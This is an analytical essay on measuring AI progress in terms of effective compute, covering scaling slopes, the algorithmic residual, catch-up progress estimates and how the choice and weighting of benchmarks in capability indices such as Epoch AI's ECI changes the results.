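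Research on loss gives some reason to expect the trend to continue smoothly. Kaplan and colleagues found a power law that held over eight orders of magnitude, so a sudden break in the next two or three would be surprising. But the index may still not keep rising at the same rate. Each tenfold increase in compute cuts loss by a constant percentage, which is a smaller and smaller absolute amount. Whether those cuts produce equal steps on the index depends on how loss translates into benchmark scores.

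Extrapolating the old line is less reliable now that developers use compute differently. Reasoning models get much of their skill from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model practices on problems whose answers a computer can check. A commenter on *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)* expected slopes to change once this stage used as much compute as pre-training. In that case, trends that combine older results with those from 2025 would be a poor guide to future results. Meta's anchor families predate the shift, so their slopes measure how scores rose with compute when developers used nearly all of it for pre-training.

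### When better recipes change the slope

When a new recipe changes k as well as b, as the switch from the LSTM to the transformer did, the compute multiplier depends on the size of the run. A developer then can't measure the multiplier once, in a small experiment, and use it at every scale, as they could if it were constant. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives the example of an algorithm whose multiplier is 2 at 10^15 FLOP and 1,000 at 10^25 FLOP.

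The difference in slope needed for such a large change is surprisingly small. With straight lines, the multiplier grows in proportion to

F^(k_new/k_old − 1)

Going from 2 to 1,000 over ten orders of magnitude requires an exponent of 0.27, so the new recipe's slope has to be only 27% steeper. The measured slopes of Meta's model families differ by more than 27%.

For a second example, suppose the old recipe has a slope of 0.16, the new one has a slope of 0.20, and switching to the new recipe at 10^21 FLOP is equivalent to doubling compute.

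| Training compute (FLOP) | Capability, old recipe | Capability, new recipe | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 2 |
| 10^23 | 1.74 | 2.03 | 6.3 |
| 10^25 | 2.47 | 2.95 | 20 |
| 10^27 | 3.21 | 3.87 | 63 |

A developer that adopts the new recipe at 10^21 FLOP and later trains with it at 10^25 will see the multiplier rise from 2 to 20 without any new discovery in between. An analyst who assumes a slope of 0.16 throughout will record this rise as better algorithmic quality. The new recipe's b appears 0.11 higher than the old one's at 10^21 FLOP and 0.48 higher at 10^25.

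Epoch AI uses this effect to help explain its high estimate of software progress. Its best guess is that better software cuts the compute needed for a given capability about tenfold a year. Over the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, that would be a factor of about a million, which is hard to believe of two models with fairly similar designs. If some of the changes made the line steeper, rapid growth in training compute would have magnified their effect. Better training data could explain much of the rest, and might itself change the slope. Controlled experiments on small models have found that the benefits of a few innovations, but not most, depend strongly on scale.

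The slope could also become shallower, in which case a method that looks valuable in small experiments would lose its advantage in a large run. Returns to extra compute might diminish too, so that neither recipe's line is straight.

Ho and colleagues consider the public data too thin to test scale dependence properly. In the test they did run, they grouped models with similar training compute and measured how fast the best capability in each group rose. If newer recipes had steeper slopes, groups with more compute should have improved faster. The median gain was about 0.3 units a year for groups below 10^24 FLOP, 0.5 between 10^24 and 10^25, and 0.4 above that. These medians show no steady trend, but the results for single groups range from 0.1 to 1.6, and neighboring groups share some models.

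The interval-scale objection also applies to that test, because it compares units gained at different levels of capability. Comparing compute at equal capability avoids the objection, but it requires training the old recipe until it matches the new one. In the example above, checking the multiplier at 10^25 FLOP would take a run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP on a recipe its developer had already abandoned.

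## Yearly growth in effective compute and its two parts

Ho and colleagues found that the capability of the best models rose by about 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). Dividing this by their average exchange rate of 0.168 units per e-fold of compute gives 3.27 e-folds, so effective compute grew about 26-fold a year. A developer who kept using one of Meta's recipes would have needed a training run 26 times as large each year to keep up with the frontier. Anthropic has assumed a fairly similar rate of 35-fold a year.

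The interval around the trend alone allows anything from 15-fold to 54-fold. The choice of k matters even more:

| Source of k | k | Yearly growth in effective compute | After dividing by 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 16 times | 3 times |
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 21 times | 4 times |
| Average | 0.168 | 26 times | 5 times |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 98 times | 20 times |

### Taking out the growth in training compute

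The last column shows the algorithmic residual, which is the yearly growth in effective compute divided by the yearly growth in physical training compute. Epoch AI estimates that physical training compute grows fivefold a year, with a 90% interval from fourfold to sixfold. At the average k, the residual is 5.3. Dividing by four or six instead of five would make it 6.6 or 4.4, a small difference compared with the effect of k.

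The yearly gain can be split the same way in capability units. Larger training runs account for 0.168 × ln 5, or 0.27, of the 0.55 units gained each year, and the residual is the other 0.28.

Ho and colleagues estimate their residual more directly. They calculate b = C − k ln F for each model, then fit a line to b against release date for models at the capability frontier. The line rises by 0.297 a year, so the residual is exp(0.297/0.168) ≈ 5.9-fold a year, which they round to six. With compute growing fivefold a year, better recipes account for 52% of the growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale. Eli's *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* gives a similar split, with 6.3-fold a year from software and 4.5-fold from compute, or a 55% share for software. The two estimates are only partly independent, because Eli took account of an informal estimate by Epoch's Anson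 Ho.

The agreement between 5.3 and 5.9 is also weaker than it looks, because the two estimates use different sets of models. The 0.55-unit trend covers every model since 2023 that set a capability record, including those whose training compute is unknown. The fivefold trend covers the models with the most training compute, regardless of their capability. The 0.297 figure comes from frontier models that have a compute estimate and, as far as Ho and colleagues could tell, were not distilled.

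In 2025 the largest training runs stopped producing the best models. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI focused on post-training a smaller model. xAI trained Grok 4 with more compute than any other known model, but it was not much better than smaller rivals, according to *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article on the news site Transformer. If compute among the record-setting models grew only threefold a year, the first route would give a residual of about nine instead of five.

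The paper's results allow a rough check. Since b = C − k ln F, lowering k steepens the trend in b in proportion to how fast ln F was growing. Switching from Llama 2's k to Llama 3.1's lowers k by 0.08 and raises the trend in b from 0.26 to 0.40 a year, so compute in this set of models must have grown by about 1.75 e-folds a year, or nearly sixfold. Because the published figures are rounded, the growth could be anywhere from about fourfold to eightfold. Dividing by five therefore seems reasonable for the period the paper covers. It is less safe for later models, because Epoch AI observed in February 2026 that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute.

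### Sixfold, ninefold and the other estimates

The sixfold figure describes models at the frontier of capability. Ho and colleagues also looked at the frontier of algorithmic quality, meaning the models with the highest b at any time, where the central estimate is ninefold a year. A small model can be on that frontier while scoring far below the best models if it scores unusually well for its compute.

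| Source of k | Frontier of capability | Frontier of algorithmic quality |
|---|---|---|
| Average of three families | 6 times (1 to 50) | 9 times (3 to 40) |
| LLaMA | 5 times (2 to 10) | 8 times (6 to 10) |
| Llama 2 | 4 times (1 to 10) | 4 times (3 to 6) |
| Llama 3.1 | 20 times (7 to 50) | 30 times (20 to 40) |
| One line through all models | 2.7 times (1.1 to 6.5) | 3.5 times (2.6 to 4.8) |

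The sixfold figure is the right one for splitting frontier progress into two parts, because it describes the kind of model that makes up the 0.55-unit trend. The ninefold figure is closer to how fast the best available methods improve, but noise affects it more. Underestimating a model's compute raises its b, as does a lucky score, so searching for the highest b tends to select models with these errors.

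Two other variants give similar or higher rates. Including distilled models gives about fivefold growth a year. The regression on log compute and release date, which is less reliable, gives about 20-fold, with an interval from 7 to 40.

Older estimates are lower. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites one in which better algorithms contributed more than four orders of magnitude over ten years and larger training runs contributed seven, or about 2.5-fold and fivefold a year. Much of the older work measured only how well models predict text, so it missed gains from post-training. Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold a year includes post-training and has an 80% interval from 2 to 50. A residual of several-fold a year seems likely, but the evidence is too weak to choose between four and ten.

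### The break in 2024

Capability scores may not have risen at a constant 0.55 units a year. When Ho and colleagues allowed the trend to change slope once, the best fit rose by 0.352 units a year before April 2024 and 0.689 afterward. At the average k, this means effective compute grew about 8-fold a year before the change and about 60-fold a year after it.

The residual changes even more sharply. If training compute grew fivefold a year throughout, it contributed 1.61 e-folds a year both before and after the break. Subtracting that from 2.10 and 4.10 leaves 0.49 and 2.49. So when the capability trend becomes about twice as steep, the residual becomes about five times as large in e-folds, rising from 1.6-fold to 12-fold growth a year. Any error in the assumed growth of compute also has a disproportionate effect on the residual, particularly the earlier figure.

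Other data support an acceleration of some kind. METR's time horizon went from doubling every seven months to doubling every four sometime in 2024, which is 1.75 times as fast. But the 1.95-fold increase in the capability trend fell just short of the twofold threshold that Ho and colleagues had set for an acceleration. The fitted break also comes five months before OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which are the usual explanation for the break. The date is only approximate, though, because so few models set records.

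Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* estimates growth of about 8 ECI points a year before April 2024 and 15 after, though some of the pre-2023 scores it uses are highly uncertain. A later Epoch AI analysis, with data up to September 2026, separates models by type instead of by date and finds growth of 6 points a year for non-reasoning models and 14 for reasoning models.

The ECI rows below assume that a tenfold increase in compute is worth 10 points, the middle of the range derived earlier.

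| Trend | Gain per year | Growth in effective compute | Residual if training compute grew fivefold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, before April 2024 | 0.352 units | 8 times | 1.6 times |
| Ho and colleagues, after April 2024 | 0.689 units | 60 times | 12 times |
| ECI, before April 2024 | 8 points | 6 times | 1.3 times |
| ECI, after April 2024 | 15 points | 32 times | 6 times |
| ECI, non-reasoning models | 6 points | 4 times | 0.8 times |
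| ECI, reasoning models | 14 points | 25 times | 5 times |

A residual of 0.8 would mean that training methods got worse between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, which is implausible. It is more likely that the assumption of fivefold yearly growth in training compute is wrong. No model in Epoch AI's data beat GPT-4 for almost a year. Claude 3 Opus then beat it by 0.3 points, with what Epoch AI understands to be a similar amount of training compute. The largest training runs may have grown fivefold a year, but the runs that produced the record scores grew more slowly over that period.

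Fitting separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models also shows a one-off jump. The reasoning line starts in September 2024, almost 5 points above the non-reasoning line, a gap equivalent to about tripling compute. A single line through both groups would spread that jump over several years and make it look like steady growth.

### Catching up with an old result

So far the residual has described progress at the frontier. People often use the same name for a different quantity, catch-up progress, which is how fast the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls after a model first reaches it. Catch-up progress is most relevant to how soon smaller developers can match today's best models.

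Catch-up can be faster than frontier progress because a developer who is behind can use the leading model to generate training data or to act as a teacher for distillation, and already knows that the result is possible. None of this helps to build a model better than any that exists. Epoch AI makes this point about distillation, which reduces the compute needed to reach a known level of capability but doesn't help a developer reach a new level with the same compute.

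Ho and colleagues measured catch-up directly as a check on their main result. They sorted models into narrow bands of capability, 0.3 units wide. Within each band, they looked for later models that used less compute than any earlier one and fitted a trend to them. The median fall in compute was about tenfold a year, but estimates for single bands ranged from 2-fold to 400-fold. They considered this method less reliable than their main one.

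Aaron Scher disagreed, and made the approach the basis of *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* in December 2025. Scher took capability scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, and compute estimates mainly from Epoch. For each of a series of score thresholds, Scher fitted a line through the models that had set a new low for compute. Some of the results were:

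| Score threshold | Models on the line | Yearly fall in compute needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8 | 9 times |
| 25 | 7 | 210 times |
| 30 | 5 | 17 times |
| 35 | 5 | 26 times |
| 40 | 6 | 17 times |
| 45 | 6 | 30,000 times |

An average of the logarithms, weighted by how much Scher trusted each threshold, gives 57-fold a year, which is rounded to 60 in the title. The median is 16-fold. Scher's overall estimate was 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

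Without the threshold of 45, the weighted average drops from 57 to about 25. The line for that threshold starts with Grok 3, a very large training run, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched the score about a week later with roughly a tenth of the compute. Scher acknowledges that nobody had found a tenfold improvement in methods that week. In a more extreme example from Ho and colleagues, GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used a fifth of the compute, which would naively imply progress of 5^12, or 240 million-fold, a year.

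Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind and a co-author of the paper by Ho and colleagues, raised several objections. One was that the result depended on Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, which are both reputed to use inefficient methods. Scher reran the analysis without them and got 44-fold for the average and 16-fold for the median. Shah accepted that this objection was wrong, but thought the drop in the average from 57 to 44 was large for removing two models.

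Shah objected more broadly that the method can't be trusted because its results range from about 1 to 19,000 in one version of the analysis, and into the billions when Grok 4 is included. Scher replied that the spread is a reason to doubt any particular number, but that most of the results are still well above older estimates of threefold a year. Shah agreed that threefold was too low for catch-up. The median is still a fair summary of the results, since a few extreme values barely change it.

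They also disagreed about reasoning models. Shah argued that training compute is no longer a good proxy for the cost of a capability now that a model can make up for less training with longer reasoning. Scher counted reasoning as ordinary algorithmic progress, like the switch to the transformer, and thought running costs were usually too small to matter for dangerous uses.

In one of Scher's examples, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed the company's Qwen2.5-72B, released seven and a half months earlier, with about an eleventh of the training compute. That is equivalent to a more than 40-fold fall in required training compute per year. But the newer model wrote seven times as much text to complete the same tests, and Scher estimates that running it through them cost about $38, compared with $3.40 for the older model. The higher running cost hardly matters to someone who needs a single dangerous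 answer, but it could cancel the benefit of cheaper training for a business answering millions of questions.

Prices offer a check that includes this cost. *The Price of Progress* (2025) tracks the cost of running whole benchmarks, which rises when a model reasons for longer. It finds that the price of a given level of performance fell between 5-fold and 10-fold a year. The paper attributes about threefold a year to better algorithms, after restricting the data to open models to limit the effect of competition on prices and dividing out cheaper hardware. Efficiency in running a model isn't the same as efficiency in training one, but the lower figure is consistent with the suspicion that some of the catch-up in training compute comes from shifting spending elsewhere.

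*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares the threefold yearly rate with two other figures, an estimate from Epoch that training requirements halve every eight months and Dario Amodei's guess of about fourfold a year. All three imply halving times of six to eight months, but they describe different things. Epoch's estimate covers pre-training, while the price trend concerns the cost of answers, so their agreement doesn't make either one a better estimate of catch-up.

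Despite the argument, Scher and Shah made similar forecasts. Scher predicted that the compute needed to match one efficient DeepSeek model would fall about 20-fold between September 2025 and September 2026, and Shah predicted about 13-fold.

### What the residual contains

The name "algorithmic" is too narrow for the residual, which includes every gain in score that the recorded growth in training compute doesn't explain. Better algorithms may be a minor part of it.

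Better training data is probably the largest part of the sixfold residual, as Anson Ho argues in a review for Epoch AI. Developers spend billions of dollars on data and have moved from raw web pages to text that they filter heavily, generate with other models or aim at particular skills. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach estimates that algorithmic progress is only about 1.6-fold a year when the data and model size stay fixed. If that rate applied at the frontier, it would account for about a quarter of the residual on a logarithmic scale.

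Distillation also adds to the residual. DistilBERT, an early example that Epoch cites, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with about 3% of the compute. Counting only the student's training run makes that look like a more than thirtyfold gain.

Reinforcement learning and longer thinking at run time are usually introduced together, and a score can't separate their effects. DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 from the base model behind DeepSeek-V3 and released it less than a month after V3. In Epoch AI's data, R1 has an ECI of 139.7 and V3 has an ECI of 133.1. This 6.6-point gap corresponds to between four and five times the compute, almost as much as a typical year's residual. R1 learned new skills in the extra training, but it also writes far more before it answers.

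Some of the gain may come from training aimed at benchmarks. To check, Ho and colleagues compared models' scores on benchmarks that major developers report with their scores on benchmarks that those developers don't report. Models scored 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, equivalent to about twice the compute, although the difference could be due to chance. A constant advantage would raise every model's score equally and not change the growth rate. If the advantage had built up from nothing over two years, it would account for a factor of about 1.4 a year, a modest part of the sixfold residual. However, the test can't detect training that raises scores on both groups of benchmarks without making models more useful.

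Errors in compute estimates also end up in the residual. Underestimating one model's compute by a factor of 3 raises its b by 0.18 units, equivalent to more than seven months of progress at 0.297 units a year. Random errors partly cancel across many models, but omissions that grow over time don't. Scher's compute figures, for example, mostly leave out post-training, which Scher thinks usually adds less than 10%, though Grok 4 used much more. If the uncounted share rose from zero to half of all training compute over two years, the residual would be too high by a factor of 1.4 a year.

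Epoch AI infers some compute figures from benchmark scores, including the 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP it lists for Claude 3 Opus. Subtracting that compute's contribution from the model's score therefore mostly recovers the assumption behind the estimate, and reveals little about how good Anthropic's methods were.

Developers also spend large amounts of compute on experiments to find better recipes. Training compute excludes these experiments, so an improvement that took thousands of trial runs to find is counted as if finding it took no compute. If experiments became harder to fund, the residual would probably shrink, even though its definition doesn't include them.

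Growth in the final training runs may also contribute to the residual. Ho and colleagues calculate that with training compute held fixed, better methods would still add about 0.3 units of capability a year. That holds only if new methods help equally at every scale. If some help more in larger runs, a possibility Forethought discusses, compute growth contributes to both factors, and a developer who stopped scaling up would gain less than 0.3 units a year.

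## How the choice and weighting of benchmarks changes the answer

Effective compute grows each year by a factor of exp(ΔC/k), where ΔC is the yearly rise in frontier scores and k is the exchange rate. Both depend on which benchmarks are in the index. If models are improving faster at coding than at recalling facts, an index with more coding tests rises faster. If extra compute also helps coding more than recall, that index has a higher k too. Because the growth factor is exponential in ΔC/k, even a moderate change in the mix of benchmarks can alter it a lot.

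### An invented example with two domains

Suppose, using invented numbers, that frontier models gain 0.9 units a year in coding and 0.3 in knowledge, and that each e-fold of compute within an anchor family adds 0.20 units in coding and 0.14 in knowledge. An index that gives coding a weight of w then rises by 0.9w + 0.3(1 − w) units a year, and its k is 0.20w + 0.14(1 − w) units per e-fold.

| Weight on coding | Units gained per year | k | Yearly growth in effective compute | After dividing by 5 |
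|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.90 | 0.200 | 90 times | 18 times |
| 80% | 0.78 | 0.188 | 63 times | 13 times |
| 50% | 0.60 | 0.170 | 34 times | 7 times |
| 20% | 0.42 | 0.152 | 16 times | 3 times |
| 0% | 0.30 | 0.140 | 8.5 times | 1.7 times |

Every row uses the same models and training runs. Raising coding's share of the composite from 20% to 80% quadruples both the growth in effective compute and the algorithmic residual.

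The effect would be larger if k stayed at 0.17 for every mix, with 12-fold growth at 20% coding and 98-fold at 80%. In this example, coding scores grow faster and also respond more to compute, so giving coding more weight raises both the composite's growth and k, which partly cancel. If knowledge had the higher k instead, the two changes would reinforce each other, and the same mixes would give 9-fold and 170-fold growth.

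When growth and k use the same weights, the composite result lies between the results for the two domains, here 8.5-fold and 90-fold growth. With different weights, it can fall outside that range. For example, dividing the growth of an index that is 80% coding by the k of one that is 20% coding gives 170-fold growth, nearly twice the figure for coding alone.

Some evidence suggests that skills respond differently to compute. In *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025) found that answering knowledge questions and writing code follow different scaling laws, even after correcting for how much of each the training data contained. They studied the best split of compute between parameters and training text rather than k, but Meta's anchor families vary mainly in parameters, so a skill that depends more on parameters should have a higher k in those families than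 one that depends more on text. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* also estimates the effects of model size and training text separately for several skills, such as mathematics and common-sense reasoning.

### Weights that nobody chose

Epoch AI gets its benchmark weights from the fit instead of setting each one by hand. It says the fit gives more weight to the benchmarks that carry the most signal.

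In the Bayesian version of the ECI, the influence of one score on a model's estimated capability is roughly proportional to

α_b² μ(1 − μ)/s_b²

where α_b is the benchmark's slope, μ is the model's expected score and s_b is the benchmark's noise level. This follows from squaring the steepness of the S-curve at that point, α_b μ(1 − μ), and dividing by the variance of the scores. Influence therefore rises with the square of the slope. ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21 and WeirdML has a slope of 0.08, so with equal noise, an ARC-AGI score counts about seven times as much for a model near their shared difficulty of 145.

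The ratio changes as models improve. For a model at 160, ARC-AGI counts only 1.6 times as much as WeirdML, because its expected score is already 96%. At 170, WeirdML counts almost three times as much as ARC-AGI. So even if nobody intended it, the index can measure an older model mainly by its skill at visual puzzles and a newer one mainly by its skill at machine-learning code.

A test's weight depends partly on how people write it. A test whose questions are similarly difficult has a steep slope, so it gets a large weight for models in its range, regardless of how important its subject is.

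The number of benchmarks in each field also affects the score. Of the 59 that Epoch AI lists, about a dozen are older tests of language, common sense and general knowledge, and at least seven are about programming. Creative writing and working out where a photograph was taken have one each, so a model that is exceptional at either gains little.

Highly specialised models can score badly as a result. In Epoch AI's table of scores, DeepSeek Coder 33B, a model built for programming, has an ECI of 95.6, almost the same as LLaMA-7B, a general model with about a fifth as many parameters. Converting that score using the LLaMA family's curve would give the coding model an effective compute of about 4 × 10^22 FLOP. That may be a fair measure of its general ability, but it is a poor measure of how well it writes code.

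Even with equal weights, the benchmarks whose scores change most have the largest effect on the average. The Artificial Analysis index weights ten benchmarks equally, and *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, which relies on the index, acknowledges that this is unprincipled because ten percentage points are easier to gain on some tests than on others. If models go from 20% to 80% on one benchmark and from 85% to 90% on another, the first gain adds 6 points to the average and the second adds 0.5.

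### The splitting problem

Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two of similar difficulty roughly doubles its weight, although the models have answered no new questions. The fit now includes two squared errors of about the same size instead of one, so matching that benchmark's scores does more to reduce the total error.

In the invented example, suppose the index began with one coding benchmark and one knowledge benchmark of equal weight. Splitting the coding benchmark in two raises the weight on coding from one-half to two-thirds. The index then grows 0.7 units a year, k becomes 0.18, and effective compute grows 49-fold a year instead of 34-fold.

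The same thing can happen in a real index. The ECI counts FrontierMath as two benchmarks, one for its three easier tiers and one for the hardest, but counts MMLU, an exam with about 16,000 questions on dozens of subjects, as one. Epoch avoids one kind of double counting by using only the corrected version of FrontierMath when a model has results on both that and the old version. But it counts both ARC-AGI and its successor, and both OSWorld and OSWorld 2.0, which test whether a model can operate a computer. A successor is usually harder, so it adds information that a plain split would not, but it also gives its field more weight in the index.

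The Bayesian version gives each benchmark its own noise level, which helps only a little. Half a benchmark is somewhat noisier than the whole because it has fewer questions. But if a model does unusually well on the whole test because of how its developer trained it, it will do unusually well on both halves, and the fit will count that as two independent pieces of evidence.

Ho and colleagues would like to fit the index to individual questions instead. Splitting a benchmark would then not change the index, but a benchmark with 16,000 questions could far outweigh one with a few hundred. Someone would still have to decide how much each subject should count.

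### Old tests for the anchors, new tests for the frontier

In practice, growth and k come from different tests because they are estimated from models of different ages. More than half of the benchmarks that Ho and colleagues list appeared after Meta's first LLaMA models. The k for those models therefore comes mostly from older tests of knowledge, common sense and school mathematics, while the recent rise in frontier scores comes mostly from newer tests of hard mathematics, coding and computer use. This mismatch is harmless if one ability drives scores on all of these tests. Otherwise, it can push the answer outside the range of answers for the individual fields, as in the example.

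Epoch has since published ECI scores for the same Meta models, so k can be measured again on an index with a different mix of benchmarks. Fitting a line to those scores against each model's compute gives the following results.

| Anchor family | ECI points per tenfold rise in compute | GPT-4 to GPT-5 on the ECI | GPT-4 to GPT-5 on the older index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 12.6 | 77 times | 190 times |
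| LLaMA | 12.2 | 88 times | 340 times |
| Llama 3.1 | 8.0 | 940 times | 6,300 times |
| Average k | 11.0 | 150 times | 520 times |

Llama 3.1 still has by far the lowest k. But the estimate for GPT-4 to GPT-5 has fallen by more than two-thirds, mostly because of the change in k. Relative to the distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5, the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 is only about 5% smaller than before, while the average k is about 19% larger. With this k, the 14 points a year that reasoning models have gained convert to 19-fold annual growth in effective compute, compared with 25-fold if k is a round 10 points per tenfold rise.

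The difference can't all be attributed to the new benchmark mix, because the statistical method and perhaps some thinking settings also changed. The scores are also uncertain. GPT-4's 90% interval runs from 120.8 to 130.1, which by itself allows multiples from 66 to 460.

The comparison also shows a weakness in how Epoch keeps its scale steady. Epoch holds two models' scores 20 points apart whatever benchmarks it adds, so any effect of the benchmark mix on that gap changes k instead. An analyst who kept an old k because the two fixed scores hadn't moved would miss this effect.

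### How much real growth rates depend on the mix

Ho and colleagues refitted their index 100 times, each time dropping a random selection of benchmarks. The median rate of frontier progress was 0.54 units a year, against 0.55 with every benchmark included, and 95% of the results fell between 0.43 and 0.64. At their average k, that range corresponds to effective compute growing 13-fold to 45-fold a year.

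The results of dropping benchmarks at random show that no single benchmark drives the trend. This is a mild test, though, because it leaves the balance between fields roughly unchanged. Dropping every coding benchmark would be more revealing. The reported range also covers only the rate of progress, whereas a full test would measure k again for each selection of benchmarks.

In another check, adding about 100 scores from before 2023 lowered the trend to 0.42 units a year, or about 12-fold annual growth in effective compute, but those scores cover an earlier period as well as older tests.

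Epoch AI's April 2026 study of whether progress had accelerated compared four measures with different contents:

- the ECI
- the logarithm of METR's time horizon, which comes from software tasks
- an index built from several mathematics benchmarks
- an index built from the second version of WeirdML

For each measure, Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier data and checked how well each one predicted later scores. The curves ranged from a single straight line to one that reaches infinity at a finite date. On the first three measures, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best. On WeirdML, a single straight line did best, with no sign of acceleration. These conclusions held across four ways of choosing which models to include.

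WeirdML allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch suggests that developers haven't aimed their recent reinforcement learning at that kind of work. It also warns that the data cover only about a year before reasoning models appeared, which makes a break in the trend hard to detect. WeirdML is therefore weak evidence of steady progress, but it gives reason to doubt that the acceleration was equally strong everywhere. If k is constant and training compute grows steadily, an index made only of WeirdML-like tests would show no jump in the algorithmic residual in 2024.

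Even two measures that both show an acceleration can differ on its size. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that progress became 90% faster on the ECI in April 2024 and 40% faster on METR's time horizon that October. If effective compute had been growing 8-fold a year beforehand, a 90% speed-up would raise that to 52-fold and a 40% speed-up to 18-fold. Dividing by fivefold growth in training compute would leave a residual of about 10 in the first case and under 4 in the second. METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic also varied widely with the choice of benchmarks.

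### One general ability or many

How much the mix of benchmarks matters depends on why their scores rise together. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories and 0.79 between benchmarks in the same one, where 1 would mean that two tests rank the models in exactly the same order. A composite needs this kind of agreement to be meaningful. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) reports that three tests of how models refuse requests had an average correlation of −0.18, because one of them ran in the opposite direction from the others. A composite of those tests would not be meaningful, however precisely it was estimated.

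Even highly correlated benchmarks can give different estimates of effective-compute growth. In the invented example, the coding and knowledge tests could rank every model identically and still imply growth of 90-fold and 8.5-fold. The estimate is unaffected by the mix of benchmarks only if the ratio of yearly growth to k is the same in every field.

In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Greg Burnham ran a principal component analysis on the data behind the ECI. He kept benchmarks from 2023 onward and models with at least eight scores, and estimated missing scores from those of similar models. The first component captured about half of the variation and gave positive, fairly even weights to tests of science, mathematics, coding and games.

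The second component, "Claudiness", was only slightly larger than random data would produce. Its largest positive weights were on tests where a model does office work, operates a computer or builds a factory in a video game. It had negative weights on video, visual physics and the hardest FrontierMath problems. The five models that scored highest on it were all Claude models, and GPT-5 scored lowest.

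Burnham describes two worlds that could produce this pattern. In the "deep" world, a single ability underlies performance on every task, so improving it raises every score. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together only because developers work on all of them at once. In the deep world, a benchmark that responds twice as strongly to the underlying ability shows twice the yearly growth and twice the k, so the ratio of growth to k stays the same and the mix of benchmarks hardly matters. In the contingent world, the ratio may differ between fields, because k in each field depends on the data a developer happened to use, and growth depends on where developers chose to invest.

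Burnham considers the second component weak evidence for the contingent world. The number of components also depends on the data analyzed. *ADELE technical blog* contrasts an earlier study of language models that found three underlying factors with another that found only one, and argues that such methods need a broader set of tests. Burnham's data also leave out the pre-2023 benchmarks that mostly determine k for the oldest anchor models, so they can't show that old and new tests measure the same thing.

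### Which mix to use

One view is that the benchmarks should reflect what people use AI for. Epoch leans this way, since it looks for tests that are diverse, economically valuable, widely used and not yet saturated. Ho and colleagues suggest that users give more weight to the benchmarks that matter for their purposes. Aaron Scher argues for letting the mix change over time. He admits that judging old models by new tasks "does rig the game against them", but he isn't sure that is worse than judging new models by outdated tasks. Someone who wants to know how cheaply a developer could match today's best model at the work people will want next year should use next year's tasks.

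The available tests don't represent economic use very well. Ho and colleagues say that their benchmarks often lack realism and probably lean toward mathematics and reasoning. Changing the weights can also look like progress. If the best models are 0.5 units better at coding than at knowledge, moving the weight on coding from 50% to 80% raises their composite score by 0.15 units. At a k of 0.17, that more than doubles their effective compute with no new model. Recalculating every past score with the new weights removes the jump, but it also changes the scores that earlier estimates relied on.

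A fixed mix avoids this, and it suits a safety rule that compares each new model with the last one tested. Over longer periods it fails because benchmarks saturate. An index frozen in early 2023 would now consist mostly of tests on which the best models score near the maximum, so it would show almost no progress. A workable compromise is to keep the mix fixed within each comparison, using the same tests to estimate both growth and k, and to update it between comparisons.

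The other option is to publish a separate score for each field, as Epoch AI does for mathematics and software engineering. It also built a cybersecurity version by adding 34 benchmarks, because the general ECI contains almost none in that field. Epoch AI's page of work by Alexander Barry, its head of capabilities tracking, gives scores from September 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the general ECI, 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering. Claude Fable 5.1 scored lower overall, at 164, but higher in software engineering, at 167.

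If a tenfold rise in compute were worth 11 points in each field, Astra would have about 1.5 times Fable's effective compute overall but about half of Fable's in software engineering. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found the same software advantage in most generations of Claude, though the mathematics gap had shrunk to within a point for two recent models.

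These scores can't provide separate growth rates because of how Epoch scales them. The boundaries between fields are also less clear than the labels suggest. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) recommends separate figures for factual recall and reasoning even within MMLU. It finds that questions on business ethics and high school macroeconomics depend heavily on reasoning, although MMLU doesn't group them with science and mathematics.

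*A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) tries to infer the divisions between abilities from the scores themselves. It estimates four abilities for AI models and groups of human test-takers: abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, agentic work and older question-answering tests. This predicts held-out scores much better than a single number does. But the data cover only 6% of possible pairings of test-taker and benchmark, and repeated fits settled on different sets of abilities until the paper added assumptions. One assumption is that each new release in a model series probably improves on the last, so the results are a poor basis for measuring how fast models improve.

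Data are also missing where a conversion to compute most needs them. No frontier models have been evaluated on the tests that best define the older question-answering ability, so recent growth in that ability is unknown. Growth in agentic ability can be measured, but k cannot, because Meta's older models would score close to zero on most of the tests. A compute equivalent for coding agents requires a new anchor family, with models of several sizes that can complete at least some of the tasks.

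## How AI developers count effective compute from small experiments

A developer can train its own anchor family, while outside analysts have to use Meta's without knowing whether its slope suits newer models. The developer also doesn't need a composite index, because it can measure loss (how badly a model predicts text), which falls smoothly with scale even among models too small to score on a hard benchmark. This gives the bookkeeping kind of effective compute, which is the number of operations in the final training run multiplied by the gain from each improvement in methods.

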